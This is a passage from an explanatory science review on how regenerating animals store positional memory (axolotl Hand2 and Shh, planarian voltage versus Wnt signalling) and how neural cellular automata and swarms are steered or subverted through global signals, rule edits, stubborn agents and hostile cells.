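The memory does not depend on a special line of cells. When the researchers removed about 89 percent of the cells descended from the embryo's Shh-producing cells, other cells made Shh instead, and the limb regenerated at about the normal speed.

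To rewrite the memory, Otsuki's team injected animals with SAG, a drug that activates the Shh pathway. Each animal had one intact arm and one with a regenerating bud. Anterior cells in the bud began to make Hand2, while those in the intact arm did not. The researchers let the limb finish growing, then amputated it again without giving more SAG. In all five treated limbs, descendants of the altered cells still made Hand2 on the anterior side. In further experiments, SAG treatment also led cells to make Shh in places where it is normally absent.

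Transplants gave a similar result. Anterior cells moved to the posterior side of an uninjured arm kept their anterior identity for two weeks. After an amputation, the moved cells that entered the bud became posterior, while those left in the stump did not. A drug that blocks the Shh pathway prevented the change. Posterior cells moved to the anterior side stayed posterior, even during regeneration, and all three limbs that received them grew back abnormally.

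The conversion was substantial but incomplete. The transplanted cells reduced the activity of 60 percent of the genes typical of an anterior bud, but increased the activity of only 23 percent of those typical of a posterior one. An earlier study, which judged cells by the extra limbs they produced in repeated operations, had concluded that Shh does not change positional memory. Otsuki and colleagues reply that the earlier study had no fluorescent markers to identify the altered cells. Their explanation is plausible, but each of the new experiments used only a few limbs, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

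Converting all the cells, even perfectly, would not produce a useful limb, because growth needs both anterior and posterior cells. Animals engineered to make high levels of Hand2 across the whole limb developed spikes or no limbs at all. A useful intervention changes only some of the cells.

### A switch with one variable

A simple equation shows how a brief signal can have a permanent effect. Let h be the amount of Hand2 in a cell and s the strength of the Shh signal from outside, both in arbitrary units:

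dh/dt = s + 2.5h²/(1 + h²) − h

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The middle term on the right is the loop through which Hand2 leads to more Hand2. It is small when h is small and levels off at 2.5 when h is large. The last term is the breakdown of Hand2, which speeds up as h increases.

Without a signal, h stays constant only when the loop exactly replaces what breaks down. This happens at h = 0 and where h² − 2.5h + 1 = 0, which gives h = 0.5 and h = 2. At h = 0.4, the loop adds 0.34 while 0.4 breaks down, so h falls to 0. At h = 0.6, the loop adds 0.66 while 0.6 breaks down, so h rises to 2. The cell therefore has two attractors, 0 and 2, and the threshold at h = 0.5 separates their basins.

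Now suppose a cell starts at 0 and receives a pulse of signal:

- **s = 0.1:** h rises to about 0.17 and stops there, however long the pulse lasts. Afterwards it returns to 0.
- **s = 0.2 for 3 time units:** h reaches about 0.35, which is still below the threshold, and falls back to 0.
- **s = 0.2 for 5 time units:** h passes 0.5 after about 4 units and reaches about 0.77. When the pulse ends, h continues to 2 by itself and stays there.

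The weakest signal that can ever flip the cell is about 0.105. Below that, breakdown catches up with production before h reaches the threshold.

No amount of the same signal can flip the cell back. At h = 2, the loop and the breakdown cancel, so any positive s pushes h higher, and removing the signal leaves h at 2. A posterior cell among anterior neighbours is in this position, since less Shh from outside does not switch off its own loop. Resetting the cell would require weakening the loop itself. If the factor 2.5 fell below 2, the upper resting point would disappear. If a drug stopped the loop completely, h would fall from 2 to 0.5 in about 1.4 time units. If the drug kept the loop off any longer, h would continue to 0 even after the loop recovered.

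One of Otsuki's experiments seems to show such a threshold. The researchers engineered anterior skin to make Hand2 at one of two levels, the higher about twice the lower, and grafted it into anterior wounds. All eight grafts with the higher level produced an extra limb, and none of the eight with the lower level did.

However, the equation leaves out several things. It cannot explain why only cells in a regenerating bud respond to the signal. Hand2 also persists in a real limb after Shh has disappeared, so something besides Shh must maintain its low level between injuries. And a cell without Hand2 is not automatically anterior. Posterior skin with a disabled *Hand2* gene did not behave like anterior skin when grafted into posterior wounds, so resetting a posterior cell would probably require switching on anterior genes as well as breaking the loop.

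### Electrical memory or positional genes

Researchers disagree about where the worms store the lasting change. Michael Levin, whose laboratory did the octanol experiments, regards the voltage pattern across the body as an editable memory of the target anatomy. The Scientist reports that he concludes from the normal-looking worms that one can edit the target so that it differs from the current anatomy. *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) compares this memory with the brain's, because cells throughout the body also use ion channels and gap junctions to communicate. An editable target has the same practical appeal as a thermostat. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) argues that someone who can read and rewrite a system's set point does not have to know how the system will reach it.

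The main alternative explains heads and tails by Wnt proteins, which are signals that cells release, and by genes that are active in particular regions of the body. Petersen and Reddien found that the gene for one of these proteins, *wntP-1*, becomes active at any wound, even one that removes neither head nor tail (Medical Xpress, 2009). When they blocked it, heads grew in place of tails. Because *wntP-1* is active at every wound, a second signal must therefore determine which end grows. That signal comes from *notum*, the gene whose inhibition moved the site of eye regeneration. According to Science in the Classroom's *Heads or tails?*, within 6 to 24 hours *notum* becomes much more active at wounds that face the missing head than at wounds that face the missing tail. Its protein inhibits Wnt signalling, so a head grows there, while a tail grows where Wnt signalling stays high.

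Researchers can make planarians regenerate with two heads or two tails by silencing genes in this pathway. A textbook figure from Macmillan shows two heads after silencing β-catenin, a protein that passes on the Wnt signal inside the cell, and two tails after silencing *notum*. In *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, Durant, Lobo and colleagues (2016) also cite experiments in which silencing *APC-1* and *axin*, which increases β-catenin, produced two tails.

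Levin's group objects that Wnt models do not explain why a two-headed worm keeps regrowing its second head, but this may not require a hidden memory. The worm's middle lies between two heads, so its positional genes are probably expressed in a mirror-image pattern, and both cut ends are missing a head. The rule that produces a head at one end would then produce one at the other. The worm's visible anatomy would carry the information from one cut to the next, as the stump of a salamander's symmetrical forearm does.

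The normal-looking worms are much harder to explain this way, because their anatomy and the few genes tested were normal. They are good evidence for some lasting internal state, but it is less certain that this state is electrical. Gap junctions carry small molecules as well as ions, so octanol could have disturbed a chemical signal. Even Neuhof, Levin and Rechavi (2016), in *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, list several other ways for information to survive when a planarian divides, including small RNA molecules, changes in how DNA is packaged, and chemical gradients that sustain themselves by positive feedback.

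Voltage clearly influences the choice between head and tail. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* reports that Marsh and Beams controlled the direction of the body axis with applied electricity in the 1940s and 1950s. Wilke explains in *Image of the Day* that a later study from Levin's laboratory found electrical signals at the start of regeneration, whereas the genes involved in regrowing body parts become active after about six hours. Octanol can also reverse the choice after the worm has begun to carry it out. When Durant's team applied it from day two to day five, after a tail gene had become active at the rear wound, the gene's activity disappeared in three of ten worms and weakened in another three.

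SCH-28080 suppresses extra heads even in worms whose β-catenin has been silenced. If voltage acted only through Wnt signalling, the drug should not work in these worms, because silencing β-catenin blocks that signal. Voltage probably also affects a later or separate step. This also makes it less clear how the drug reset two-headed worms. Since they received it after the cut, it may have prevented a head from forming at one wound instead of rewriting a record in the rest of the body. The new tail would then have restored a normal axis, which the worms kept after later cuts.

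The nervous system is a third candidate. Nogi and Levin (2005) pointed out that a wound needs information from far away, and the nerve cords can carry it. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a computer model in which the direction of the nerves helps determine the body axis. They tested it with L-shaped cuts that displaced the nerve cords, and concluded that the nervous system guides whether a wound grows a head or a tail. This explanation also came from Levin's laboratory, so the dispute is not only between his group and others.

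"Pattern memory" can mean two things. In the broad sense that Neuhof and colleagues use, a memory is any lasting change that affects later responses. The altered worms and cells with an active Hand2 loop both have one. The narrower sense, a stored picture of the whole anatomy, is a much stronger claim. A worm can grow a second head if just one wound responds differently, because its existing genes can then direct the growth. The altered head shapes would be better evidence for a detailed picture if they had lasted.

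### What has been repeated

Levin's laboratory has repeatedly produced two-headed worms with octanol, including in the 2019 study, which used the same dose. At least three groups have separately reported the effects of silencing β-catenin, so that part of the Wnt explanation has broader support. The voltage difference in normal-looking worms and the 34 percent reset are the results that other laboratories most need to repeat, because the case for electrical storage depends on them.

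Such tests need untreated controls from the same stock. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, a critique of another claim by Levin's group, cites a report of four two-headed worms in a single untreated culture of *G. dorotocephala*. Spontaneous cases are too rare to plausibly account for 23 percent of recut worms, but they could mislead researchers in a small experiment.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

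Voltage and gene activity influence each other, so finding that both differ in altered worms would not show which one stores the change. These experiments would be more informative:

1. **Measure the tail voltage of many normal-looking worms, then cut them all.** If voltage is the store, worms whose tails have returned to normal should regrow one head every time. Worms with depolarised tails should sometimes grow two.
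2. **Change the voltage without cutting.** Depolarise the tail of an intact, untreated worm, wait for the drug to wash out, and cut the worm in plain water. Electrical storage predicts that some worms will grow a second head. If the change is stored in positional genes, they should regrow normally unless the treatment has also altered those genes.
3. **Compare the activity of all genes in the tails of altered and untreated worms.** If there is a difference, reverse it while keeping the tail depolarised. If the gamble disappears, depolarisation alone cannot be what maintains it.
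4. **Try to specify something other than a head or a tail.** If voltage stores a detailed picture, different voltage patterns should produce different lasting layouts, such as a head on one side of the body. If it only affects a choice at each wound, they should produce only different combinations of heads and tails.

The 2016 review describes a possible experiment to test how a planarian stores the shape of its head. The experimenter would kill half of a round-headed planarian's stem cells with radiation, replace them with stem cells from a pointed-headed species, and cut off the head after the two kinds had mixed. The Wnt explanation predicts that a head will grow, but not its shape. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* similarly describes the mechanisms that rebuild the brain as mysterious beyond the need for stem cells and a correct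 axis. The electrical explanation does not yet predict the shape either, because nobody knows which voltage pattern corresponds to which head. According to the review, regrowth might not stop, because neither kind of stem cell could reach its usual target.

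## Steering a trained system with a signal to every part

A designer can use backpropagation to calculate a signal that steers a neural cellular automaton toward a chosen result, just as they would use it to adjust the rule. The signal may be a vector added to every cell, a matrix that multiplies every cell's state, a small change to the shared rule, or a condition supplied only at the start. Biologists can soak a whole worm in a drug, but they cannot calculate which drug would produce a particular anatomy.

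### A goal vector at every step

Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022), in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a single rule to produce ten emojis. Their system, GoalNCA, represents the chosen emoji as ten numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. A small encoder network turns these into one number per hidden channel, and the program adds those numbers to the hidden channels of every living cell at every step. Because all the cells receive the same numbers, the signal identifies the emoji to form but not a cell's position in it.

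The encoder and the rule train together. As in the "persist" recipe, the program keeps a pool of earlier states, but it chooses the state and the goal independently. It may therefore pair a state that has already grown into a smiley with the goal "salamander", and the rule then has to turn the smiley into a salamander. After training, GoalNCA could change any of the ten emojis into any other and keep the result stable. An encoder that received the picture itself instead of ten numbers gave sharper emojis but needed more than 100,000 extra parameters.

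In another task, the goals were to stay in place or to move up, down, left or right. The target was a salamander that shifts by one pixel every eight steps. Training used a 64-by-64 grid, but afterwards a person could steer the salamander along new routes on a 192-by-192 grid for thousands of steps. Like a glider in the Game of Life, the salamander moves across fixed cells, as those ahead of it take on the pattern and those behind it go blank.

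Sudhakaran and colleagues trained the salamander with every cell updating at every step, then also tested it with a lower chance of each cell updating. At 75 percent, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 50 and 25 percent, it lost some of its shape and moved only slightly in the chosen direction. They describe this as robustness when only a portion of the cells receive the goal, but a cell that misses the goal at one step will often receive it within the next few. Even at 25 percent, only about 6 percent of cells would miss ten steps in a row. A stricter test would permanently withhold the goal from some cells and check whether their neighbours can pass it on.

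Sakour's digit model also receives its goal at every step, as ten extra inputs to the network. A separately trained classifier recognised 96.3 percent of 1,000 digits grown this way. Its main error was reading about 30 percent of the 1s as 8s, apparently because the stroke sometimes grew sideways. Sakour started every training run from a seed, so the model was never trained to turn one finished digit into another, such as when a 3 receives the signal for 7.

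### A matrix applied to a frozen model

GoalNCA's designer has to choose the goals before training the rule. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues instead took a trained lizard model and left its rule unchanged. At every step, they multiplied the 16 numbers in each living cell by the same 16-by-16 matrix. Training adjusted only this matrix, starting from the identity matrix, which changes nothing. They required the matrix to be symmetric, which left 136 numbers to adjust. They trained matrices for six changes: turning the lizard red, turning it blue, and removing its tail, its head or various legs.

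Adding a constant vector, as GoalNCA does, would probably have failed here. Adding 0.1 to a channel at every step raises it by 10 in 100 steps unless the rule removes the excess, and a frozen rule cannot learn to do that. A matrix can suppress a channel by multiplying it by 0.9 at every step, which shrinks it to less than 1 percent of its original size in 50 steps without pushing it past zero.

The matrix for the tailless lizard worked both during growth and on a finished lizard. The tail grew back when the researchers stopped applying the matrix at step 500, and disappeared again when they reapplied it at step 1,000. None of the six changes lasted after its signal stopped. The matrices still worked better than planting hostile cells among the lizard's own, which the researchers also tried. The headless lizard was the least successful, because it also lost details such as the white markings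 on its back. Randazzo's team suspects that the matrix suppressed an internal structure that produces both the head and the markings.

The researchers could also vary the strength of a change with a single number, k:

A_k = kA + (1 − k)I

A symmetric matrix acts on certain combinations of channels independently and multiplies each by a fixed factor. If A multiplies one combination by 0.8, then A_k multiplies it by 1 − 0.2k. For the tailless lizard, this gives:

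| k | Factor in this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | No tail |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Part of a tail |
| 0 | 1 | Normal lizard |
| −0.5 | 1.1 | Longer tail |

A negative k amplifies whatever A suppresses, so the tail gets longer. As k falls further below zero, the lizard becomes unstable and eventually grows without limit. Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the matrix also disturbs the signals that regulate growth, and they compare the result to cancer.

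To combine the changes made by two matrices, A and B, the researchers used the matrix k_A A + k_B B + (1 − k_A − k_B)I. This works as intended if both matrices act on the same combinations of channels, which separately trained matrices generally do not. Combining the tailless and legless changes still largely worked when the two coefficients added up to 1, and almost produced the intended lizard when both were 1. But in both cases the whole lizard began to drift vertically across the grid.

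Using both changes at full strength is riskier because their effects add up. If A multiplies a combination by 0.4 and B multiplies it by 0.3, the combined matrix multiplies it by −0.3, so the combination's sign flips at every step. The researchers found that patterns were generally more stable when the coefficients summed to at most 1.

### A small change to the shared rule

A designer can also edit the rule in every cell at once, leaving the cells' states alone. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, did this with low-rank adaptation, a common method for fine-tuning language models. A rank-one change to a table of weights uses two lists of numbers, a and b, and adds aᵢbⱼ to the weight in row i and column j. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (3, 0, −1) add 3, 0 and −1 to the first row and 6, 0 and −2 to the second. Their rule has 12,416 parameters, but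 a rank-one change to it needs only 320 numbers. A rank-16 change is the sum of 16 rank-one changes.

They started from a rule that grows a fish emoji of 37 by 37 pixels and trained two rank-one changes to it, one for width and one for height. Training covered 25 combinations of sizes from 25 to 49 pixels. To multiply the width by d, the program adds the width change in proportion to log d, so the amount is zero when d is 1, and doubling and halving use equal and opposite amounts. The two changes also worked for sizes not used in training, including some outside the training range.

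Without further training, the changes learned from the fish also resized a green lizard, a red fire extinguisher and a different fish, and largely preserved their details. This worked because all these rules share a base. Hartl and colleagues had trained that base on 120 emojis together, with a separate rank-16 change for each emoji. Two rules trained independently may use their intermediate units in a different order, even if they grow the same picture. A change meant for the seventh unit of one rule would then alter something unrelated in the other.

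From the same base, they trained about 25,000 more rank-16 changes for emojis in the styles of several designers, then looked for the main directions of variation among these changes. The first two roughly matched the emojis' width and height, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value. Moving the rule for a cowboy hat along these directions squeezed or stretched the hat, but also altered its brightness. The average difference between one designer's emojis and all the others gave a direction that adds that designer's black outlines but also shrinks the figure. A similar comparison, using emojis made of two matching parts, gave a direction that splits a figure in two.

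The directions for width and height found this way had little in common with the changes trained on the fish. Quite different edits can therefore change the same feature, and they can have different side effects. The main directions capture only coarse features, and reproducing a particular emoji in fine detail takes thousands of directions.

The ability to repair damage did not transfer. The emoji rules had not been trained on damage, and adding a low-rank change to a finished rule did not make it significantly better at repair. Training a new change from the common base, with damage included from the start, did improve repair for one emoji. But when the researchers added the difference between that emoji's new and old changes to another emoji's rule, the resulting rule was largely dysfunctional. Many of these rules seem to control size in a similar way, whereas repair may depend on how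 each rule builds its own figure.

These experiments show that a small edit can redirect growth, but not that it can steer a running system. Training used a separate pool of states for each size of fish, so it never required a finished fish to change size. A strict test of steering would apply the edit to a finished fish and check whether it shrinks or stretches.

### Instructions supplied only at the start

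If the signal stops after the first step, the cells have to preserve the information themselves. Stovold (2023), in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, put a code into four hidden channels of the seed cell, and one rule grew hearts and geckos in three colours, depending on the code. Training covered up to 200 steps, and after that the figures tended to fall apart, sprout other figures or turn into them. For example, one blue heart sprouted a green heart and then turned red.

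To find out how the cells store the code, Stovold trained another rule to grow 16 geckos, one for every combination of legs, and then damaged finished geckos that should have had all four. The wounds closed within 40 to 50 steps, but the geckos often ended up with fewer legs. The cells apparently kept no separate record of the code and relied on the shape of the remaining body.

Giving the code to every cell does not guarantee that it lasts either. In *Multi-Texture Synthesis through Signal Responsive Neural Cellular Automata*, Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2024) wrote a code for one of up to eight textures into every cell at the start, then let the cells change it. Most of their automata were stable for about 6,000 steps before one of the textures developed patches of another. Smaller networks lost the code sooner. One with about 3,300 parameters began mixing textures after about 1,000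 steps, and one with 1,500 parameters was stable for only about 500 steps.

The code can last longer if the cells cannot overwrite it. *EngramNCA* (Guichard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which eight of each cell's 16 channels are private. A cell can read its own private channels but not its neighbours', and the growth rule cannot change any private channel. The growth rule first learns to grow simple parts, such as a lizard's torso or leg, from seeds with different codes. A second rule, which changes only the codes, then learns to make the growth rule add a head, legs and a tail to the torso. When the researchers switched off the second rule, the finished lizard kept its shape. However, private channels leave fewer channels for communication between cells. In preliminary tests, making more channels private reduced the quality of the picture and its regrowth after damage.

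A designer can also supply a whole starting picture, or pre-pattern. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026) trained a network that calculates each cell's starting colour from its coordinates and the chosen emoji. They trained it together with the cells' rule so the two could divide the work. The pre-patterns were only coarse versions of the emojis, and a more powerful network did not bring them much closer to the targets. Montero and colleagues conclude that a pre-pattern helps by putting the cells on an easier path, even if it does not start them closer to the target.

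Montero and colleagues also compared their pre-pattern model with a version of GoalNCA. During training, each cell in both models had a 75 percent chance of updating at each step. When they lowered this to as little as 25 percent, the pre-pattern model's error barely rose, while GoalNCA's rose quickly. The pre-pattern model also stored up to 16 emojis with less loss of quality, using about 1,400 parameters to GoalNCA's 1,500. But the comparison concerns pre-patterns more than timing, because a pre-pattern gives each cell a clue to its position, whereas GoalNCA's cells had to get this information from the edges of the grid. They also trained without a pool of earlier states, so their results show how well the model reaches its target but not how long it stays there.

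### Holding a system away from its target

Applying the matrix makes the system settle into a tailless lizard, but the rule and its target stay the same. Once the matrix is removed, the missing tail is damage that the rule repairs, however long the matrix was applied.

A change can outlast the signal only if the rule has another attractor when no signal is present and the signal moves the system into that attractor's basin. The Hand2 loop in the axolotl seems to work this way, since a temporary signal can leave a cell in a different lasting state. The lizard model had learned only one picture, so it may have had no tailless attractor. Randazzo and colleagues partly attribute the failure to the lizard's ability to regenerate and expect that other models might recover less easily.

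Training can provide the second attractor. Stovold trained a gecko to change from green to red when one cell received a signal for one step, and to change back at the next signal. The new colour stayed after the signal ended, and the switching worked for up to 28 signals in informal tests. An earlier version turned red and then green again but did not respond to further signals. Its second green state looked like the original but must have differed in the hidden channels. Giving the signal several times during training fixed this.

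| Method | Training needed in advance | After the signal stops | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal vector | Rule and encoder, on all goals | Outside training | Mixed pictures during a change |
| State matrix | One matrix per change, for a finished rule | The original target returns | Lost details, drift, unlimited growth |
| Low-rank change | A common base, then one edit per kind of change | Removing the edit restores the original rule | Sometimes altered brightness or size |
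| Code or pre-pattern at the start | Rule, on all targets | Unprotected codes lasted from about 200 to 6,000 steps | Other figures or textures appear later |

A temporary change can be an advantage because an operator can stop applying the matrix if it causes unlimited growth, although the lizard might not recover. But the operator has to keep applying the matrix for as long as the designer wants the change. For a system that is already running under a rule nobody can retrain, the matrix is the most practical of these methods. If the designer knows the possible goals beforehand, it seems better to train the rule on all of them and on the changes between them, as GoalNCA does.

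### Whether this is still "without central control"

Sakour argues that the digit model has no global generator, because no part of it sees the whole image. Hartl and colleagues point out that their edits do not prescribe what individual cells do. That is a fair description of how the picture forms, because choosing one of ten emojis takes less than four bits, while the visible channels of a 64-by-64 emoji contain 16,384 numbers. The rest must come from the trained rule and the cells' interactions with their neighbours.

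One sender still chooses the goal for all the cells, however, so a wrong signal misdirects them all at once. The pre-pattern is more centralised in one respect, because it gives different cells different values and so requires a map of the whole grid. But it is applied only once, just as an experimenter places the seed robots for a Kilobot swarm only once. The state matrix requires no map, but its sender has to keep transmitting.

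These systems still fit the definition of self-organization in which no part directs the others, since the sender is outside the system. They would not suit a swarm that has to change its goal after losing contact with its operator. The signal also needs a channel that reaches every robot, such as the lamp that guided surplus Kilobots out of their starting block. Messages between neighbours would not be enough unless the robots had learned to pass the new goal on.

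## Steering and subverting a system through a few members

A designer who cannot signal every member of a system may still be able to steer it by controlling a few whose behaviour spreads to the rest. The behaviour of a faulty or hostile member can spread in the same way.

### One agent that never changes

Suppose each agent in a network holds a number, such as a heading or an estimate, and repeatedly replaces it with the average of its own number and its neighbours'. Researchers call an agent stubborn if it never changes its number. If the network is connected and has one stubborn agent, whose number is 12, all the others converge to 12.

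In a chain of three agents, A, B and C, let A be stubborn at 12 while B and C start at 0. B averages all three numbers, and C averages its own with B's:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 5.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.44 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.45 | 9.67 |
| 20 | 12 | 11.75 | 11.62 |

From step 1 onwards, the remaining gaps shrink by a sixth each step. If A also averaged with its neighbour, all three agents would settle at about 3.4, so A's influence comes from never changing its value rather than from its starting value.

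The same thing happens in any connected network. Once the numbers have settled, each ordinary agent's number equals the average of its neighbours' numbers. For the agent with the lowest number, this is possible only if all its neighbours have that number too, and the same then applies to their neighbours. Following the connections eventually leads to the stubborn agent, so the lowest number must be 12. The same argument applies to the highest number, so every agent ends up at 12.

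A group with several stubborn agents generally does not reach agreement. If one end of a five-agent chain stays at 12 and the other at 0, the three agents between them settle at 9, 6 and 3. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that every agent ends at a weighted average of the stubborn agents' numbers, and that the other agents' starting numbers have no lasting effect.

A designer can steer the system this way with little effort, although it can be slow, since doubling the length of a long chain roughly quadruples the time it takes. An attacker can do so just as easily, because the averaging rule applies in exactly the same way to a leader the designer chose and a sensor stuck at 12.

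### An informed minority

Animals in a moving group often have to follow others without knowing which of them, if any, know the way. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated such groups. Each animal turns away from any neighbour that is too close. If none is, it moves towards the neighbours within a certain range and aligns its direction with theirs. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction, g, which they combine with the direction d that the social rules give them:

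new direction = (d + ωg) / |d + ωg|

Both d and g are arrows of length 1, and ω is the weight of the preference. With ω = 0.5, an informed animal whose neighbours lead it north but which prefers east heads about 27 degrees east of north. Informed animals therefore still respond to their neighbours. The other animals have no preferred direction and cannot recognise the informed ones.

The group followed the preferred direction more accurately as the share of informed animals rose, but with diminishing returns. Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed animals to reach the same accuracy. This is probably because the uninformed animals have no preferred direction, so even a weak but consistent influence accumulates. Couzin and colleagues mention that about 5 percent of the bees in a honeybee swarm can guide it to a new nest.

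In groups of 50 with five informed animals, strengthening those animals' preference (ω) made the group more accurate but also more likely to split, because the informed animals paid too little attention to the rest. The value of ω mattered much less with one informed animal or 25.

The researchers also tested groups of 100 in which two sets of informed animals preferred different directions. With five informed animals on each side, the group took the average direction if the two preferences were similar, and picked one of them at random if they were far apart. With six against five, it usually picked the majority's direction, although no animal could count how many were on each side. A designer could use this to combine several unreliable guides. But if five informed members favored one direction and four favored another, an attacker could reverse the group's choice by adding two informed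 members to the smaller side.

### Robots among cockroaches

Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, tested this kind of steering on live animals. They put 16 cockroaches in a round arena one metre across, with two shelters that were each large enough for the whole group. Cockroaches explore at random and rest where it is dark, and they rest for longer when others are beside them. In the researchers' model, the rate at which a cockroach leaves a shelter is:

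θ / (1 + ρ(k/S)ⁿ)

Here k is the number of cockroaches in the shelter, S is its capacity, and θ is lower for a darker shelter. ρ and n determine how strongly the presence of other cockroaches affects the leaving rate. If n is 2 and the term with k is large, doubling k cuts the leaving rate to about a quarter. A shelter with a small early lead in numbers therefore gains cockroaches until it holds most of the group.

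For the mixed groups, the researchers replaced four of the 16 cockroaches with small robots wrapped in paper that carried the scent of male cockroaches. The robots followed the same model and also stayed longer where others were present. Given two identical dark shelters, the mixed groups clearly chose one in 28 of 30 three-hour trials, much as groups without robots do.

The researchers then made one shelter lighter than the other and programmed the robots to prefer it. Groups without robots had settled on a shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and chose the lighter one in 27 percent of those. With robots, that share rose to 61 percent. In the other 39 percent, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter.

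The robots thus shifted the odds but did not control the result. Their model also made them respond to the cockroaches, so they could leave the lighter shelter. Robots that never left it might have been more effective, or the cockroaches might have settled in the darker shelter without them. The experiment did not compare the two kinds of robot. It also needed a quarter of the group to be robots, far more than the 5 percent of informed bees, perhaps because the robots had to overcome the cockroaches' own preference.

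### Hostile cells in a trained automaton

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, the study that steered a lizard by multiplying every cell's state by a matrix, also tried to control a system through only some of its cells. Its first target was an NCA that classifies handwritten digits. The cells are arranged in the shape of a digit, and each exchanges signals with its neighbours until all the cells classify the shape as the same digit.

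The researchers froze this model's rule and trained a second rule for hostile cells, to make the whole group answer "eight" for every digit. The hostile cells could influence the other cells' states through the usual signals but could not change their rule. During training, 10 percent of the cells were hostile. Training took as few as 2,000 rounds, about a hundredth of what the original classifier had needed, and afterwards the group often answered "eight" with only 1 percent of its cells hostile. When the researchers removed the hostile cells after 200 steps, the group returned to the right answer for most digits, but not all.

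The lizard was much harder to capture:

| System | New target | Hostile share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | "Eight" for every digit | 1% | Often succeeded |
| Lizard | No tail | 10% | Tail gone, tail shortened or lizard unstable |
| Lizard | Red instead of green | 10% | No effect |
| Lizard | Red instead of green | 20–30% | Unstable |
| Lizard | Red instead of green | 60% | Red at first, unstable later |

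The researchers arrived at 60 percent by raising the share of hostile cells until an attack worked, so it is not an exact threshold. The figure also makes the capture look more complete than it was, because most of the red cells were the hostile cells themselves. To check whether the hostile cells had influenced the others, the researchers hid them at step 500 and found that a handful of the original cells had also turned red.

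Randazzo's team suggests that the classifier is easier to take over because its cells must be able to change their answer at any time. If someone turns a 1 into a 7 by adding a stroke at the top, nothing changes around the cells at the bottom, so they must update based on signals from far away. The lizard's cells never have to switch to another pattern. The researchers therefore expect that a growing NCA trained on several pictures would be easier to attack.

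Stovold's gecko, whose training included changes of colour, needed a signal to only one cell to change colour. The signal arrived through a special input that the cells can read but not write to, and the rule had been trained to respond to it. Because the gecko was built to be steered this way, it doesn't show how easily an attacker could capture it by other means.

Differences in training also complicate the comparison between the classifier and the lizard. The classifier's cells had already been trained to output "eight", but the lizard's cells had never been trained to be red. The attack on the classifier therefore only had to move the system to an existing attractor, while the attack on the lizard probably had to hold it in a state that its rule kept pulling it away from. This could explain the difference in results even if readiness to change played no part.

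A fairer test would compare three lizard models of the same size. The first would learn only the green lizard, the second would learn a green and a red lizard from different seeds but never switch between them, and the third would also learn to switch. The researchers would then try to turn each green lizard red using the same share of hostile cells. If the hypothesis is right, the model that can switch should be clearly easier to turn red than the one that only knows both colours.

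### Hostile cells that spread

The hostile cells in these experiments stayed where the researchers put them. Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues (2022) let hostile cells multiply in *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*. In their model, each mature cell follows one of two rules, and a new cell can grow only beside a mature cell of its own type. A hostile cell can switch off an original cell only by sending signals through the shared channels that cause the original cell to die under its own rule.

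A two-by-two square of hostile cells, placed at random inside a finished pattern, was enough to take over the whole pattern. One set of hostile cells turned a green lizard red, another removed its tail, and a third changed a bug into a butterfly. A single hostile cell was also enough to remove the tail. In training, the hostile cells at first left the original cells alone, so the researchers had to add a penalty for every original cell that survived.

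So the lizard resisted hostile cells only while they were a small minority. When they took over, they replaced nearly all of the original cells rather than making them adopt the new target. The classifier usually recovered when its hostile cells disappeared, but the lizard can't, because too few of its original cells are left.

Cavuoti and colleagues also used the method to repair patterns from the "grow" recipe, which form correctly and then decay. They added cells meant to make the patterns last. A lizard that decays at about step 200 needed only a three-by-three square of new cells. For a butterfly that vanishes at about step 120, they replaced 3 percent of the cells, although the trained cells later worked at 1 percent too. A firework that explodes at about step 140 needed 50 percent of its cells replaced.

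The researchers suggest that longer-lasting patterns need fewer new cells because those cells have more time to spread. Time cannot be the only factor, since the butterfly decays sooner than the firework but needed far fewer new cells. The researchers point out that the butterfly also decays differently. An emptying grid leaves room for the new cells, whereas an exploding pattern competes with them.

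Penalising changes to the weights produced hostile rules close to the original ones, though starting with fewer hostile cells required larger changes. Inspecting the cells' rules for large differences might therefore miss some attackers.

### Robots that fail without malice

A broken robot can hold back a swarm even without an attacker. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied ten e-pucks that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot avoids others that are too close, and if it has not had to do so for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the robots whose infrared signals it can detect. It can tell whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not the light's direction. Robots in the light keep slightly farther from others than robots in the shade do, and this difference moves the group towards the beacon. The method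 needs at least five robots to work.

The researchers switched off parts of one or two robots and measured how long the others took to leave them behind, in ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Mean time |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
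| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, and four of ten runs failed |

A completely dead robot is only an obstacle, but one that cannot move and still signals is much worse, because the others keep turning back towards it. It is in effect a stubborn agent whose position never changes. Even in the six successful runs with two such robots, up to three working robots stayed behind with them.

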